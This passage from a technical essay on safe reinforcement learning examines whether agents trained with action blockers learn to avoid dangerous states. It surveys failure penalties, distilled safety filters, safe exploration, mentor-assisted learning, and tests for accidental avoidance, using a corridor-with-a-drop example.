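The argument depends on the agent's body carrying out the action the agent chose. If "stay" in cell 3 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning into "right" at each step, an agent that waits there has a 63% chance of falling within 1,000 steps, however low it values the drop. If a blocker catches these slips during training, the agent doesn't learn from them that standing so close to the edge is risky.

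Exploration has the same effect. An agent that picks one of its three actions at random 5% of the time goes right from cell 3 about once every 60 steps. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a *trap* as a state that causes a permanent loss, and notes that learners with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* points out that this risk remains after training if exploration continues.

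Further learning can reverse the ranking of the two values even in an agent that never explores, as the forgetting in Pong suggests. The ranking is easier to reverse when the values are close.

The inequality also has to hold at every entrance. If a region has 1,000 entry actions and the agent ranks each one correctly with 99.9% probability, independently of the others, the chance of ranking them all correctly is 37%. An agent may never visit the states where its ranking is wrong, but pursuing reward can also lead it to them, as happened at the top of the screen in Road Runner.

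Finally, the argument doesn't cover an agent that starts inside the region or is blown into it by a gust of wind. Its next action depends on the values it assigns inside the region, which didn't matter while it stayed outside.

### Penalties large enough to close it

Designers often close the boundary with a penalty for failure. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough finite penalty always works in a deterministic world, provided that every path outside the kernel fails within some fixed number of steps $T$. Write $V_{\min}$ for the lowest value inside the kernel. Any penalty above

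$$p^* = \left[R_{\text{out}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]\frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}$$

is then sufficient. A larger penalty does no harm in theory, because an optimal agent never pays it, though in practice it can make learning unstable.

The threshold rises with the reward beyond the edge. Suppose the corridor's drop lies at the end of a slope from which the agent cannot return, failure takes at most ten steps, and each step on the slope earns 10. At a discount of 0.9, the threshold is about 151. If each step earns 20, it rises to about 380. A longer delay before failure also raises the threshold, as it does for Thomas and colleagues' penalty. If failure takes up to twenty steps and each step earns 10, the threshold is about 601. A penalty that is large enough for one reward can therefore be too small after a designer changes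 the task.

The result also applies only to designers who want no failures at all. If they tolerate a small risk, the best policy may take a dangerous action occasionally. The penalty that makes this policy optimal gives the dangerous and safe actions equal value, so always taking the dangerous action is also optimal.

A blocked agent never reaches the failure that carries the penalty. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, penalize the intervention instead. When the agent proposes an action that is too risky compared with what a backup policy would do, the backup policy takes over. The learner's data records the run as ending there with a reward of −1. Ending the run makes this harsher than a penalty alone. In the corridor, at a discount of 0.9, a penalty of 10 put "right" only 13 points below staying. If the blocked attempt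 also ends the run, the gap grows to 40.

Wagener and colleagues give a safety guarantee that holds after the blocker is removed. If the learned policy's return in the penalized version of the task is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, the policy's discounted probability of failure is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than the backup policy's. The backup policy only has to be safe when run from the agent's starting states.

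This bound is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is very small. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so at a discount of 0.99 the largest possible return is 100. A policy within 1% of that has an $\varepsilon$ of 1, and the bound then allows any probability of failure. To keep the added risk below 1%, the learner has to come within 0.01% of the largest possible return. Few practical algorithms can be shown to come this close.

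### Small errors at the edge

A learned policy rarely reproduces a safety limit exactly, so it helps to know how far an error can carry the agent. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* bounds this distance for robots that control their velocity directly. The filter, a control barrier function, limits a robot's speed of approach to $\alpha$ times its distance from a safety margin around the obstacle. If the unfiltered policy never exceeds this limit by more than $\nu$, the robot enters the margin by at most $\nu/\alpha$, no matter how long the policy runs.

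For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 2 per second and the policy is at most 0.1 meters per second too fast. Once the robot is 5 centimeters past the boundary, the rule requires it to retreat at 0.1 meters per second, so even with the largest error it stands still. The errors don't accumulate, and a margin wider than 5 centimeters prevents a collision.

This requires a limit on the worst error, while training measures only an average. The paper therefore adds a second assumption: the unfiltered policy may not visit any set of states more than $C$ times as often as the training procedure sampled it. If $\rho$ is the width of the margin, the probability of colliding with a given obstacle at a given step is then at most

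$$\frac{C\;\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]}{(\alpha\rho)^2}.$$

If the policy reaches a state that training never sampled, no finite $C$ exists and the bound no longer applies. This is another reason to train on synthetic states beyond the boundary.

### Inferring safety from nearby states

Other theorems let an agent judge unvisited states for itself. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, give each state a safety score, which must stay above a threshold $t$. The agent doesn't know the scores in advance, but it can take noisy measurements where it stands. It may treat a new state $s$ as safe if some state $s'$ that it already considers safe satisfies

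$$\ell(s') - L\,d(s,s') \;\geq\; t,$$

where $\ell(s')$ is a cautious lower estimate of the score at $s'$, $d$ is the distance between the states and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the score can change. The agent also checks that it can reach the new state and get back without crossing unsafe ones.

The theorem assumes that the score varies smoothly, that measurement errors are bounded, and that the agent knows exactly where each action leads. The agent also needs a set of safe states to start from, with safe paths between them. If these conditions hold, then with high probability the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

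Turchetta and colleagues tested the method on a map of Mars. A simulated rover had to explore a 120-by-70-meter area with a crater it could enter but not leave. It explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without entering the crater. Two other versions failed, one without the safety rule and one without the check for a way back. The rover used a less cautious setting than the theorem requires, and the researchers had to tune its assumptions about the terrain.

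The smoothness assumption fails at a cliff. Suppose the safety score in the corridor is the reward for entering a cell, and the threshold is 0. The scores in cells 0 to 3 rise by 1 per cell, so $L=1$ fits all the agent's data. With that value, the agent certifies cell 4 as safe, since $3-1=2$, and dies if it enters. The true $L$ is 103, because the score falls from 3 to −100 in one step. An agent given this value can't certify any new cell, since even the best permitted score gives only $3-103=-100$, so it stays in the cells it already knew to be safe. The designer can't tell from the permitted cells which value to use.

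### Asking a mentor

An agent that can't judge a situation could ask for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do in each situation it meets. They assume *local generalization*, which means that for any two situations $x$ and $x'$, if the agent in $x$ takes the mentor's action for $x'$ instead of the mentor's action for $x$, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$.

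This assumption isn't enough by itself. In the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, with the safe action in each chosen independently, so advice about one section doesn't help the agent in another. Each wrong guess adds little risk, but the risk accumulates. An agent that takes a 1% risk 1,000 times has a 0.004% chance of surviving.

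The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks for help when the current situation is too far from every situation in which the mentor recommended the action the algorithm chooses. As the number of steps grows, the gap between the agent's and the mentor's chances of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. With $n$ features describing each situation, the bound on the gap shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ over $T$ steps. Halving the bound takes 8 times as many steps with one feature and about 2 million times as many with ten.

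*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes, where an action can permanently change what the agent is able to do. Under similar assumptions and without any resets, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its requests for help become rare. The paper describes the algorithm as not yet ready for practical use.

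A cliff violates local generalization too. On a continuous floor that ends at 3 meters, a mentor would allow a small step forward just before the last safe position but not at it. The two positions can be arbitrarily close, yet copying the advice from one to the other changes the chance of survival from 1 to 0, so no finite $L$ is large enough. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case in which the risk of cancer jumps for spots larger than 3 millimeters on an X-ray. They reply that a good description of the situation would count spots of 3 and 3.1 millimeters as dissimilar. Likewise, an agent that sees the edge could treat the last safe position as unfamiliar and ask the mentor, but an agent that only measures its position in meters has no reason to ask.

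In Kosoy's method, the agent starts with a finite list of possible worlds that includes the real one, so the method doesn't need to assume smoothness. The agent also has an advisor who never enters a trap and who takes a best long-term action with probability above some $\epsilon$. The agent takes an action itself only if, in every world it still considers possible, the advisor might take the same action. Otherwise it lets the advisor act and watches.

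Suppose the list contains the two corridors, except that the prize now pays 100 for every step the agent stays there. In cell 3, the agent hands control to the advisor. If the advisor goes right, cell 4 can't be the drop. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the advisor stays put 44 times in a row, cell 4 is very unlikely to hold the prize, because an advisor who knew the prize was there would do this with a probability below 1%. The agent learns which corridor it is in without risking a fall. A blocker is less informative than this advisor, because it may block the best action forever.

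The theorem bounds both the share of reward the agent loses and the number of times it asks the advisor for help. Making the planning horizon 10,000 times longer lowers the bound on lost reward by a factor of 10 and raises the bound on requests by the same factor. If a cliff could be anywhere, the list of possible worlds has to be long, and with ten times as many worlds, the agent needs a horizon about a million times longer for the same bound on lost reward.

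### Tests for accidental avoidance

An engineer can rarely verify all these assumptions, but can change something that shouldn't matter and check whether the agent still avoids the dangerous state. Such tests belong in a simulator, with the blocker off. The table shows three of them on corridor agents with a discount of 0. Each agent stays in cell 3 if it chooses greedily. The last column gives the chance that it steps into the drop if it instead samples its action from a softmax of its values.

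| What training recorded for a blocked "right" | Value of "right" | All values start at 5 | Every normal reward is 5 lower | Chance of "right" per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (values started at 0) | 0 | falls | falls | 3.5% |
| The reward for stepping back | 2 | stays | stays | 21% |
| A fine of 10 | −10 | stays | stays | 0.0002% |

The second agent passes two tests and does worst in the third, so no single test is enough.

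**New seeds, architectures and starting values.** Hamilton and colleagues used ten seeds per set-up, which still leaves a lot of doubt. If all ten agents stay safe, the same training could still produce unsafe agents up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence. With 30 safe agents, the limit is about 10%. Testing one agent thousands of times doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Saunders and colleagues used their Pong blocker with different network architectures and another learning algorithm, but they left it on, so they tested the blocker and not what the agents had learned. It would be useful to repeat this with the blocker off, and to train more agents whose networks start with high values for every action.

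A proposed test is to put a larger reward beyond the danger and check whether the agent still avoids it. Li and colleagues did something related when they trained robots on false rewards. In the longer corridor, where some runs start beyond the drop, a straight-line fit gave the fatal step a value of 4 when the reward for going right from cell 5 was 6. With a reward of 2, the fit would give 2.67 and the agent would stay, although the drop is just as deadly. An agent whose network has learned a penalty of 10 for "right" in cell 3 should pass the test. The designer has to retrain the agent with the new reward, or give the new reward to an agent that plans with a known reward function, because a frozen policy can't respond to a reward it has never observed.

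*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* provides a good example of testing whether policies avoid dangerous states when they approach them in unfamiliar ways. Policies trained with three robots and four obstacles had to control sixteen robots, without retraining or a filter, in a layout where every robot crosses the middle.

| Training | Collisions with 3 robots | Collisions with 16 robots |
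|---|---|---|
| Filtered experience only | 8% | 100% |
| Filter's decisions on synthetic states only | 0% | 2% |
| Both | 0% | 7% |

The figures are the share of episodes with at least one collision. The first policy looked fairly safe in the familiar scenes, but it failed every time in the crowd, which created near-collisions that its filtered experience had never contained. An engineer could test a single robot by keeping it away from one side of a pit throughout training, then starting it on that side with the blocker off.

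**Further training.** Regular tests without the blocker, like those of Könighofer and colleagues in Snake, can catch avoidance that comes and goes. If the agents keep learning after the blocker is removed, as Carr and colleagues' did, the time until the first violation is more informative than the total number of violations, because after the first one the agent has experienced what it is supposed to avoid. A stricter test would continue training with the blocker long after the agent has mastered its task, and regularly test frozen copies without it.

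A recovery test would start a blocked agent just beyond the edge of the forbidden region, with the blocker off, and count how often it gets back. Reddy and colleagues came close to this when they started agents near a trap that the agents had rarely approached in training. The starting states have to lie inside the viability kernel, since no policy can recover from outside it. On an icy slope where only "left" leads back up, an agent that merely ranks "right" below "stay" in cell 3 could pass every test at the edge but slide to the bottom when started beyond it.
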